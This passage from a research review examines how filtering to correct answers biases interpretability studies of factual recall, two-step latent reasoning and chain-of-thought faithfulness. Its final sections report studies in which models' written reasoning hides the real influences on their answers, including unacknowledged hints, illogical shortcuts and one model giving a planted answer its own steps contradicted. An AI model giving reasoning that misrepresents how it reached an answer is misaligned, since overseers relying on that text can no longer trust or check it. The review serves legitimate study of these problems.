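Saynova and colleagues next combined 330 exact-recall samples, 340 heuristic ones and 330 guesses. The average for this mixture broadly reproduced the original pattern, with the middle-layer MLPs again appearing decisive. Yet 67% of the samples were heuristic ones or guesses, which don't support that conclusion when traced separately.

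As with circuit scores, the average doesn't show how the effect is spread across prompts. The average effect of 6.6 points that Meng and colleagues reported for the MLPs could come from a gain of about 20 points on a third of the prompts and no gain on the rest.

The mixture shows that the familiar pattern can appear when most of the data lacks it. As Saynova and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the original result arose this way. An important difference is that the known facts in the original data were all correct completions, while the mixture includes wrong guesses, such as "Russia" for a record label from Berlin, and answers about invented people, for whom no answer is correct.

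The individual traces contain much of the information that averaging removes. A small neural network trained on them identified the right one of four scenarios 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

### Blocking attention to the subject

Causal tracing shows where information is sufficient to restore an answer. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to test how that information reaches the last position in the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. They blocked that position from attending to chosen earlier positions, in nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL at a time, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

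They also analyzed only correct answers, using the same procedure to select 1,209 prompts. They concluded that recall has three steps: early MLPs add information about the subject at the end of its name, the relation (such as "is owned by") passes to the last position, and attention heads there extract the matching attribute from the subject.

This account rests partly on two measurements. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers caused a fall of up to 60%, and blocking the rest of the prompt in earlier layers caused a fall of 35% to 45%. Saynova and colleagues repeated the experiment separately for each scenario.

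| Prompts | Fall from blocking the subject | Fall from blocking the rest of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts (Geva and colleagues) | up to 60% | 35–45% |
| Exact recall | 80% | 15–45% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics | little or none | 20% |
| Generic text | 7% | 50% |

The exact-recall results support the claim about the subject, since the fall is even larger than in the original data. The claim about the rest of the prompt looks weaker. Saynova and colleagues conclude that their exact-recall results don't support it, and that the original figures seem to average over recall and guesswork. That conclusion may be slightly too strong, because the top of their 15–45% range matches the original figure. But the rest of the prompt clearly matters more for guesses than for exact recall, which makes sense if the model has little other information to use when it guesses.

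The heuristics row averages results for two kinds of cue, whose effects partly cancel. Blocking the subject made the answer more likely when the wording of the prompt suggested it, and slightly less likely when a person's name suggested it.

### How far to trust the four scenarios

The scenarios also differ in answer probability, which tends to be high for exact-recall prompts and low for guesses. When Saynova and colleagues repeated the tracing on the least probable answers within each scenario, the last position in the prompt became more important. Part of the contrast between scenarios may therefore reflect the model's confidence rather than how it reaches its answer, and dividing by the total effect doesn't remove this influence. Zhang and colleagues matched errors and successes on IOI by answer margin, and matching samples here by answer probability would help to separate the two.

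The filters also miss some cues. GPT-2 XL can't have memorised facts about invented people and places, yet it gave 1,771 confident answers about them in which the filters found no cue. For instance, it linked "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. The filters found a single cue in 8,352 samples, which suggests that they miss up to about one in six cues. Over half of the misses concerned capital cities, where the name test doesn't apply.

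The exact-recall set is what remains after several strict filters, similar in purpose to those that remove guessable questions from two-step tests. It is useful for studying recall, but its 1,322 samples cover only 191 facts, all about fairly popular subjects. It can't be used to estimate how often GPT-2 XL recalls facts in ordinary use.

### Newer models and the same filter

GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and Llama 2 from 2023. Research on newer models has complicated the account of where facts are stored, but most of these studies still begin by discarding wrong answers.

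In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran causal tracing on several model families, using 100 correctly completed facts. In GPT and LLaMA models, early MLPs at the end of the subject's name were important, as expected. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen, attention in the earliest layers mattered more than the MLPs. Tests of this finding gave mixed results. Keeping those attention outputs corrupted while restoring everything else barely reduced the effect, but setting them to zero supported the finding.

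The difference between models seems more likely to be real than to come from the 100 facts containing different proportions of recall and guesswork for each model. Nothing in the PRISM results suggests that different proportions would move the effect to early attention at the subject.

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest sets of layers that must process the subject before the model can answer. They let only the chosen layers process the real subject and gave the layers in between activations from a prompt about someone else. On average, about five of the 32 layers in LLaMA 3.1 8B were enough, and seven of the 36 in Qwen3 8B. For roughly 80% of the prompts, a second and usually deeper set of layers also worked. Hochman and colleagues call the view that specific MLP layers store facts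 "simplistic and misleading".

Their data consisted of 2,000 correctly completed prompts for each model. The substitute subject had to produce a different answer, which excludes some shortcuts, such as prompts whose wording leads to the same answer for everybody. But a model could still meet this requirement by guessing somebody's nationality from their name, so some of these layer sets may describe how the model processes names rather than how it recalls facts.

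Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) report more about their filter in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. They studied models in which each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. For each model, they needed 256 prompts with single-token answers on which the model preferred the right answer strongly enough and the noise did enough damage. They went through 390 prompts for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 581 for Mixtral-8x7B, so the filter kept 65.6% and 44.1%, respectively.

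Lu and colleagues found that one expert in Qwen3 accounted for about half of its layer's average effect, while no single expert stood out in Mixtral. They then relaxed the filter, collected 512 prompts per model, and saw the same contrast. This is good evidence that the exact threshold didn't produce the result, but weaker evidence about prompts that fail even the relaxed filter. Because the filter kept different prompts for each model, they treat the two models as separate case studies.

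The original location also appears in a different type of model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied causal tracing to four models, including diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. All four had an early site at the end of the subject's name, mainly in the MLPs, and a late site, mainly in attention. The effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models.

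### Putting the wrong answers back

Researchers have a practical reason for leaving out wrong answers. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, explain that a wrong completion of "The capital of USA is" might be "New York", which is a mistaken fact, or "the best city in the world", which isn't an attempt to name the capital. Even with "New York", a program can't easily detect where the answer ends unless it is given the intended answer.

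The main analysis used only correct answers and found that the first token of an answer needs more layers than the later ones. Another model, Gemini 2.5, then identified the mistaken facts and marked where each one ended. On two-token answers, the first token still needed more layers than the second in all four models tested. Leaving out wrong answers therefore made little difference to that conclusion.

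Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) focused mainly on wrong answers in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*. They tested whether the MLPs had retrieved the right answer while the model processed the subject's name. They converted each MLP's output into scores for every word in the vocabulary and counted the answer as retrieved if it ranked in the top 1% at any layer.

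| | Llama-2 7B | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-J 6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all queries | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Errors where the answer was never retrieved | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Errors where it was retrieved but not selected | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

In a version of causal tracing adapted to errors, retrieval failures depended mostly on MLPs in lower layers, while selection failures depended mostly on attention in upper layers. This result fits the account of recall based on correct answers, and also shows that a model can fail at either stage.

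The proportions are less certain, because the retrieval test is easy to pass. If a word's ranks in Llama-2's 32 layers were random and independent, it would reach the top 1% in at least one layer about 28% of the time. The real ranks are neither random nor independent, but some errors in the last row may still be cases where the model never knew the fact.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of right and wrong answers. LLaMA-3-8B answered only 3,506 of the paper's 12,293 factual prompts correctly. Keeping only the correct answers would therefore remove 71% of the data, compared with 0.7% of the original IOI prompts, so the selection gap could be far larger.

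They divided the errors by how much the answer depended on the subject. If blocking attention to the subject changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer, they called the error associated. Saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago would be an associated error, because the model has learned a strong connection between Obama and Chicago, but not the one the question asks about. There were 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

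Inside the model, associated errors closely resembled correct answers. Corrupting the subject's representation in early layers, or the last position's representation in later ones, had a similar effect on both. Unassociated errors depended much less on the subject.

Part of this similarity is circular, because Cheang and colleagues used attention to the subject to define the groups. They acknowledge this and rely on the other two interventions as independent evidence. That evidence is more convincing, but all three interventions measure some form of dependence on the subject, so we should expect their results to be related.

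They also tested whether a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, could tell errors from correct answers. The best probe for LLaMA, which used activations from the last position, scored 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers who left out associated errors could therefore conclude that a model's activations reliably distinguish its errors from its correct answers. For the most popular subjects, 14% of answers were associated errors, compared with 1% for the least popular.

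If the same early states at the subject's name matter for both "Honolulu" and "Chicago", their activity shows that the model is using something it has learned about Obama, but not that the answer is true. This is compatible with the mechanism Meng and colleagues proposed only if "facts" includes associations that are false or don't answer the question.

Cheang and colleagues divided the wrong answers by mechanism but kept the correct ones in a single group. Because their threshold is the average for correct answers, some correct answers must fall below it, and a few may be lucky guesses like those Saynova and colleagues describe. A full comparison would divide the correct answers in the same way as the wrong ones.

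A model can also answer a question wrongly even when it has the relevant knowledge. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gave models the first token of the right answer to questions they had got wrong. On English questions with multi-token answers, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, while random, incorrect or generic first tokens didn't help. A filter that keeps a fact only if the model starts the answer correctly therefore discards many facts the model can complete when given the first token.

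## Two-step questions and the case for removing shortcuts

A language model asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" may work out that the performer is John Lennon and then recall that Lennon married Yoko Ono. Or it may have learned only that the words "Imagine" and "spouse" tend to go with "Yoko Ono". Both routes give the right answer, so a study that counts every right answer as reasoning will overstate how often the model combines two facts. Heuristic answers to single-fact questions cause a similar problem, but the case for leaving out easy inputs is stronger here, because an answer the model can give without identifying Lennon is no evidence that it can combine the two facts.

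Researchers call Lennon the bridge entity. They call the reasoning latent if the model must answer immediately, without writing out any steps.

### Ruling out shortcuts

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (*Hopping Too Late*, 2024) generated 82,020 two-step questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and gave them to six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. One example is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the answer is "Yoko Ono". They also gave each model two shortened versions of every question. In this example, "The spouse of the performer is" catches answers that the model gives just because somebody is famous, and "The spouse of Imagine is" catches answers that it gives from the title alone. If a model gave the correct answer to either version, they dropped the question for that model. This removed 10% to 14% of the questions, depending on the model.

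The filter drops a small share of the questions, but most of those may be ones the model gets right. Suppose a model answers 200 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the filter drops 120 questions, including 110 of those 200. Removing 12% of the questions then cuts measured accuracy by about half, from 20% to 90/880, or about 10%.

Testing a model on shortened questions can't show whether it has memorised the answer to the full question. A stricter filter would drop every question whose starting point and answer appear together in a training document, but this is hard to do reliably for a training set of billions of pages. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) cites earlier evidence that memorised answers explain much, but not all, of models' success on two-step questions.

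To avoid the problem, they trained four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts about couples and birthplaces, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the 693 couples, the training data also included the two-step question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine the two facts. For the other 243, the models could usually name the spouse's birthplace if they wrote out the steps, but they were no more accurate than chance when they had to answer immediately.

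Models can still sometimes combine facts without a shortcut. When Balesni and colleagues invented only the first fact (such as somebody's favourite programming language) and relied on the model's existing knowledge for the second (who created that language), Llama 3 8B answered about 20% of the two-step questions correctly. It knew the second fact about 65% of the time, so it correctly answered roughly a third of the questions for which it had both facts. No shortcut could have linked an invented person to the right answer, so this is very good evidence of two-step reasoning. The test in which both facts were invented excluded shortcuts just as well, but it gave a misleadingly low estimate of this ability.

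Llama also did better than chance when both invented facts appeared in the same training document. Balesni and colleagues count this as two-step reasoning but suggest that the model may have learned to link the first entity directly to the last. This possible shortcut is a good reason to filter on co-occurrence even if no document states the combined fact.

### Failures when the model knows both facts

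A model that can't recall whom Lennon married will fail the "Imagine" question however well it combines facts. Biran and colleagues therefore studied failures only where the model had answered both single-fact questions correctly. Such failures are common. *Layer-Order Inversion*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), sorted questions the same way but did not filter out shortcuts. Llama 3 8B answered both single-fact questions correctly for 1,029 of the paper's two-step questions, but got 420 (41%) of those two-step questions wrong. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes this gap between recalling facts and combining them as persistent.

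Biran and colleagues compared these failures with questions the model answered correctly. They used a method called Patchscopes to find out when the model identifies the bridge entity. Patchscopes copies the activations at one word and layer into a separate prompt, which leads the model to describe what they represent. If the activations at "Imagine" produce a description of John Lennon, the model has completed the first step by that layer.

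| Model (number of layers) | Bridge found, successes | Bridge found, failures | Average first layer, successes | Average first layer, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 56% | 41% | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 49% | 48% | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 46% | 46% | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 63% | 57% | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75% | 78% | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73% | 61% | 5.0 | 6.3 |

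The models identified the bridge nearly as often when they failed as when they succeeded, so most failures don't seem to come from missing the first step. Studying only the successes could not have shown this. The final answer appeared in later layers, at the last word of the question. In LLaMA 2 13B's successes, for example, it first appeared around layer 17, compared with layer 8 for the bridge.

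Biran and colleagues' proposed explanation is that the first step sometimes finishes too late. A model runs through its layers once, in order. If it identifies Lennon only after the layers that hold the fact about his marriage, it can't go back to look that fact up.

The timings support this only weakly. The bridge appeared later in failures than in successes in four of the six models and earlier in the other two. In three of the six, the difference was half a layer or less. The averages also cover only the questions on which Patchscopes found the bridge, which for some models were fewer than half of the questions.

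Biran and colleagues also report that, in five of the six models, information tends to pass from "Imagine" to the last word at earlier layers in failures, possibly before the model has finished the first step. Part of this difference may come from how they measured it. They blocked the last word's attention to "Imagine" at various layers. For successes, they counted a layer as important if the right answer disappeared, while for failures they counted it if the output text changed at all. The looser criterion could well pick out earlier layers.

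### Putting later activations back into earlier layers

If a model identifies the bridge too late, a second pass through the earlier layers should help. Biran and colleagues tested this with a method they call back-patching. They saved the activations at one word in a later layer, then ran the question again with those activations inserted at the same word in an earlier layer. Depending on the model and the word, this corrected 32% to 66% of the failures.

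This is better evidence for their explanation than the timings, because the corrections used only the model's own activations and weights. But they counted a failure as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has almost 500 pairs to try. Some corrections may have been luck, and nobody could match these rates in practice without knowing in advance which pair to use. They also report that accuracy stayed at 100% on questions the model had originally answered correctly. This doesn't show that back-patching is harmless, because the same rule counted an answer as correct if at least one pair left it intact.

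The successes and failures weren't fully matched either. For a question to count as a success, the model had to get the first step right, but it didn't have to answer the second step correctly when asked it separately. The samples included up to 100 successes and up to 50 failures for each type of bridge entity, so the mix of types may differ between the two groups. Matching on type would show whether the timing differences are real.

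Layer order also can't fully explain why models fail two-step questions about invented facts. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to learn the first facts in layers 0–12 and the second ones in layers 12–24, the order that two-step reasoning needs, but it still failed. They suspect that a model trained to produce "Hay" as an answer may represent the name in a form that it can't use to look up the next fact.

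### Longer chains and the missing filter

Liu and colleagues argue that the neat order, bridge then answer, comes from studying only two-step questions, usually written from fixed templates. They applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four steps. On two-step questions, the bridge appeared in Llama 3 8B at around layer 4.6 and the answer at around layer 10.1. On four-step questions, the answer appeared at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. They conclude that models recall many related facts at once and then select among them.

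The reversal is less clear in GPT-J, the other model tested. On four-step questions, its answer appeared at layer 9.5 on average, later than all three bridge entities.

A bigger problem is that Liu and colleagues screened the successes they analysed with checks on the single facts but not on shortened questions. A shortcut would produce the same reversal, with the answer appearing before its bridge entity. They interpret the early answer as something like intuition, and suggest that shortcuts occur when the model relies on it directly. But without a shortcut filter, we can't tell from their data whether the reversal also happens when the model reasons through every step. This is probably the best example of why the filter is useful.

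### What the filters cost

A shortcut test can also remove examples of genuine reasoning. "The spouse of Imagine is" makes little sense as written, so a model might infer that "Imagine" stands for its performer, identify Lennon, and then recall Yoko Ono. The full question takes the same two steps, but the test would count this answer as a shortcut.

A model may also use true two-step reasoning and a shortcut at once. Balesni and colleagues cite evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku has circuits for both. So, as with the cues in single-fact questions, the availability of a shortcut does not prove that the model depended on it.

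The questions left after filtering on co-occurrence are unusual. People mostly ask about things that others have already written about together, and the filter removes those questions. The rest are more like "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?"

Successes on the surviving questions can also be scarce. Pythia 12B had 74,056 questions left after the shortcut filter. Biran and colleagues took up to 100 successes for each of at least eight types of bridge entity but ended up with only 172, so at most one type can have reached 100. Conclusions about how Pythia reasons therefore depend on a small and probably uneven set of questions. When Balesni and colleagues gave newer models questions from the same dataset, many of the models scored zero in most categories if they couldn't write out their steps.

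Filtered scores are also harder to compare between models, because each model answers a different set of questions.

A study could resolve most of this by reporting the model's accuracy on all questions, the number each filter removed, how many of those the model had answered correctly, and its accuracy on the rest. Accuracy on all questions measures how often the model succeeds by any method, while accuracy on the remaining questions measures how often it succeeds when the known shortcuts are unavailable.

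Accuracy alone wouldn't show whether the model used two steps or a shortcut on the removed questions, so researchers should run the same intervention on the removed and retained questions. They could replace the activations that represent Lennon with those for another performer and count how often the answer changes to that performer's spouse. If this worked as often on the removed questions as on the retained ones, the filter would have discarded many questions that the model answers in two steps. If it rarely worked on the removed questions, the filter would have discarded mostly questions answered by shortcuts, and the selection gap would indicate how much those shortcuts had inflated the original score.

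### Two-step reasoning in newer models

The results from 2024 are out of date as measures of what models can do. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, designed questions to resist shortcuts instead of filtering out questions with shortcuts afterwards. One question is who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year given by 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The two facts are largely unrelated, and each question template has so many possible answers that always guessing the most common one would score below 5%.

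| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts with a count from 1 to 300 added after the question. The count contains no useful information but gives the model more positions at which to compute. Without the count, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt used a workaround and estimated a little under a 10% chance that the workaround seriously inflated the scores.

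Even when no question allows a shortcut, measured accuracy on two-step reasoning depends on which facts the questions use. On a subset chosen for better-known facts, Opus 4's accuracy rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%.

Small models still do poorly on two-step questions. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. Each prompt listed three birth years and pairs of people born in the same year, then asked for a birth year that could only be found by combining two of these facts. Most models scored near the 33% expected from guessing, although all of them scored at least 99% on the one-step version. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

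GPT-6 Astra can follow much longer chains of reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates questions by how long people need to solve them and tests whether models can answer without written reasoning. Earlier models managed questions that take people two or three minutes, and early indications suggest that Astra can manage ones that take 30 minutes. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without...*, Rohan Subramani (2026) at first suspected that Astra had seen the test problems in training, and wrote 24 new prompts to check.

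Four of these prompts ask for the same chemical element. Its atomic number is the number of letters in the surname of the inventor a city's airport is named after. The prompts differ only in how they identify the city.

| How the prompt identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but the river is the longest one through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
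| The same, but Ulm is Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The answer never changes, so a model that only guessed a likely element would probably do about as well when the description of the city gets longer. Astra's accuracy falls with nearly every added step, which suggests that it is working through the chain. The test is small and, as Rohan Subramani says, unsystematic, but Astra never did worse than Sol on any of the 24 prompts.

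Rohan Subramani suggests that Astra's looped design may help, because a looped transformer runs its activations through some of the same layers more than once and so has several chances to retrieve facts stored in the early layers. If so, the design does routinely what back-patching did by hand.

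## Scoring written reasoning only when the answer is right

In the two-step tests, models had to answer immediately, but normally they first write out their steps in what researchers call a chain of thought. This text often reads like an explanation of how the model reached its answer. Chain-of-thought faithfulness is the degree to which the text reflects the computation that produced the answer. Some researchers measure faithfulness only on questions the model answers correctly. Pan and Pan found that filtering this way raised one model's score from 50.7% to 58.1%, although it is doubtful that their score measures faithfulness.

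### Editing a step or planting a hint

One common test is to change the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If a model gives the same answer without half of its reasoning, the answer probably didn't depend on that half.

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) edited single steps in additions by GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. To add 111 and 435, the model writes 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. They changed 511 to 611 at the start of the second sum. A model that uses the written number should continue with 641, while one that has worked out the result some other way should still write 541. Across five steps, the model followed the edit 39.3% of the time on average.

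This test is complicated by the model's ability to detect the edit. When Kang and colleagues let it continue writing, it openly corrected the error in 73% of the 60 responses they labelled by hand. For one step, they also made the change inside the network instead of in the text. The model mostly followed changes made in layers 5 to 19 and mostly did not follow changes made in earlier or later layers. They suggest that it uses the early layers to check for errors and then avoids numbers that look wrong. If so, editing a step reduces the model's reliance on that step, which is what the test is supposed to measure.

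The other common test adds a hint to the question. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) gives an example in which a model correctly identifies the temple-mound builders as the Mississippian culture, but switches to "Hohokam" when the prompt adds that a Stanford professor favors that answer. A second model then judges whether the written reasoning describes the professor's opinion as an influence on the answer. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length, described this influence in 59% of such switches, compared with 7% for a similar model without that training.

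### An arithmetic test with known answers

Pan and Pan used arithmetic problems in which later steps depend on earlier ones. A program can solve every version, so the right answer is always known. A simple problem might define S1 = 6 + 4, S2 = S1 × 3 and S3 = S2 − 7, and ask for S3. They presented each problem in three conditions, as separate tasks.

- The factual condition is the original problem, and the model is correct if it answers 23.
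- The intervention condition replaces one step with a fixed value, such as "S2 = 12 (given)". The right answer becomes 12 − 7 = 5, and the model "complies" if it answers 5.
- The placebo condition makes a change that doesn't affect the answer, such as writing 4 + 6 instead of 6 + 4. This was a check on the problems, and they don't report it as a result for each model.

The faithfulness score is the share of problems on which the model complies. The table shows the results for ZhipuAI's model GLM-5.3.

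| | Complied | Did not comply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answered correctly | 299 | 216 | 515 |
| Original answered wrongly | 208 | 277 | 485 |
| All problems | 507 | 493 | 1,000 |

The estimated compliance rate is 50.7% (507/1,000) on all problems and 58.1% (299/515) after filtering. The model complied on 42.9% of the problems that the filter drops.

Pan and Pan tested four deployments that made some errors. They call them "deployments" because the same model behaved quite differently on two services.

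| Deployment | Problems | Accuracy | Compliance, all | Compliance, correct only | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | 1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | 7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |

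The gaps for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are not statistically significant. Those runs were small, and the models made fewer errors, so the filter had less to remove. Scoring only correct answers also moves DeepSeek-V4-Pro from first to third in compliance, although the top three models are too close for either ranking to be reliable.

The main planned analysis compared right and wrong answers within each deployment and then pooled the comparisons. The odds of complying were 1.70 times as high when the model had solved the original problem (p < 0.000001). Without GLM-5.3, the association was still significant, but much less clearly (p = 0.025). This is good evidence that the gap exists on these problems, though most of the evidence comes from one deployment.

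How missing answers are counted makes a small difference. Pan and Pan counted 87 of the 1,600 responses as failures to comply because they were missing or unreadable. These were somewhat more common on problems the model had got wrong, so counting them as failures widened the gap. Dropping them reduces the gap from 7.36 to 7.14 points for GLM-5.3 and from 1.57 to 0.92 for GLM-5.2. All four gaps stay positive.

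### How difficulty can produce the gap

The model is less likely to solve either the original or the edited version of a hard problem. Scoring only correct answers therefore selects mostly easier problems, on which compliance is higher. This can produce a gap even if correctness and compliance are unrelated among problems of equal difficulty.

Pan and Pan grouped the problems by number of editable operations to see how much of the gap difficulty might explain. GLM-5.3's accuracy fell from 75% on problems with one editable operation to 30% on those with eleven. Differences between the groups accounted for about 3.1 points (42.8%) of its 7.4-point gap, and the rest arose within groups.

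The 42.8% is an association, and it depends on how difficulty is measured. Grouping the same problems by how far the edit moved the right answer gave a share of 26.6%. Operation count is also an imperfect measure, since compliance fell from 92% with one operation to 32% with seven but was 55% with eleven. Some of the unexplained part may be difficulty not reflected in the count, such as awkward numbers.

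### How a collider can produce the gap

Keeping only correct answers can bias the score even when every problem is equally hard. Relying on the written reasoning and having a shortcut can each lead to a correct answer, so correctness is a collider, meaning a common effect of two causes. Selecting cases by a collider can create a link between causes that are otherwise unrelated.

Suppose a model relies on its reasoning in half of all cases and, independently, has a shortcut in half of them. Either one is enough for a correct answer.

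| Relies on reasoning | Has a shortcut | Share of cases | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 25% | Correct |
| Yes | No | 25% | Correct |
| No | Yes | 25% | Correct |
| No | No | 25% | Wrong |

The model relies on its reasoning in 50% of all cases, but in 67% of cases with correct answers (two of the three equally common groups). Keeping only correct answers also creates a correlation between the two causes: a shortcut is present in half of the remaining cases where the model relied on its reasoning, and in all of those where it didn't.

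Scoring only correct answers can also make reliance on the written steps look rarer than it is. This happens if relying on them makes a correct answer less likely, perhaps because the model makes slips in them. Pan and Pan show that this scoring could reverse a comparison between two models. In their example, the first model relies on its reasoning 45% of the time and the second 70%, but among correct answers the figures are 50.4% for the first and 30.8% for the second. The reversal requires extreme assumptions, including that reasoning without a shortcut succeeds only once in a thousand attempts. When Pan and Pan raised that success rate to 10%, almost no combination of the other values they tried produced a reversal.

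Their experiments give little reason to think that shortcuts caused the observed gaps. The problems contained a planted answer that the model could copy, and under neutral framing the detector found no case of a model using it. However, the detector would miss a model that silently copied a correct planted answer, and 72% of the planted answers were correct. But the simple model in which either route guarantees a correct answer also fits badly, since it predicts a gap of 47.7 points for GLM-5.3, over six times the observed gap.

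In a small follow-up, some models used the planted answer when the prompt explicitly told them to, but GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did not. DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed a wrong planted answer on all 12 problems that could reveal this, so it got all 12 wrong. In one case, its written steps reached the right result, but it gave the planted answer anyway. A filter that keeps only correct answers would discard this clear example of unfaithful reasoning.

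### What compliance measures

A bigger problem than the filter is that the score doesn't reliably show whether a model follows its written steps. Pan and Pan give the model a new problem with one value filled in and have it start from the beginning, rather than changing a step in its own reasoning. This avoids the difficulty that Kang and colleagues found, because nothing in the new problem looks like an error. But a model that ignores its written steps and calculates the answer some other way will still comply if its arithmetic is good, and a model that follows its steps will fail if one of them contains an arithmetic mistake, such as 12 − 7 = 4.

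Compliance may therefore depend largely on whether the model can solve a second problem of similar difficulty. If so, the gap mostly shows that a model that solves one problem is more likely to solve a variant of it, which is to be expected. GLM-5.3's totals fit this interpretation, since it solved 51.5% of the original problems and 50.7% of the edited ones.

The details match less closely. With one editable operation, GLM-5.3 solved 75% of the originals and 92% of the edited versions, probably because the supplied value left it much less to work out. With three, it solved 56% of the originals but only 38% of the edited versions. Qwen3.8-Max, which Pan and Pan used as a control, solved all 20 of its original problems but only 12 of the edited ones. Something about the edited problems therefore often causes failures, but it isn't clear what. The planted answer stayed the same after the edit,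 so it would help to know how often the wrong answers matched it.

The errors on the original problems are also odd. GLM-5.3 gave wrong answers to a quarter of the arithmetic problems that had one editable operation, but solved 99.5% of a set of Boolean logic circuits. The wording of the arithmetic problems, or the service that ran the model, may have caused some of the errors that seem to be due to difficulty.

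The formula for the selection gap still holds, whatever the score measures. The experiment shows that a correctness filter can move a score of this kind by about seven points, but not that published faithfulness scores are seven points too high.

### Filters in published tests

Pan and Pan also reviewed 18 papers on faithfulness and related tests to see which responses each scored. They chose the papers by hand, so the review can't show how common each practice is. Three of the filters they found remove quite different inputs.

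| Filter | Responses scored | Responses left out |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The answer is right | All wrong answers |
| Agreement | The model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning | Questions on which writing out the steps changed the answer |
| Switching to a hint | The answer changes to the hinted one | Questions on which the hint didn't produce that change |

Two papers include some analyses that score written reasoning only when the answer is right, and others without that filter. In one of them, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for illogical steps that models used without admitting it when solving problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. They dropped wrong answers to avoid counting ordinary mistakes as unfaithful reasoning. They also dropped problems with easily guessed answers,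 leaving 215 of 326.

This is a sensible filter for finding examples, and Arcuschin and colleagues describe the resulting rates as a lower bound. Comparing models is harder, because the number of correct solutions ranged from 41 for Qwen 72B to 172 for DeepSeek-R1. The choice of problems clearly matters, since 65% of new solutions to problems that had already produced a confirmed shortcut contained one, compared with a baseline of 18.8%. Models trained to reason at length used fewer shortcuts, but they also solved more problems, presumably including harder ones. If harder problems lead to more shortcuts, the filter would have made these models look worse, so it probably doesn't explain their advantage.

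In the same paper, Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and looked for models that systematically gave the same answer to both. One of those answers must be wrong, so keeping only correct answers would have removed one answer from each contradictory pair and hidden the contradiction. The researchers scored all 4,834 pairs and found unfaithful reasoning on up to 13% of them, depending on the model.

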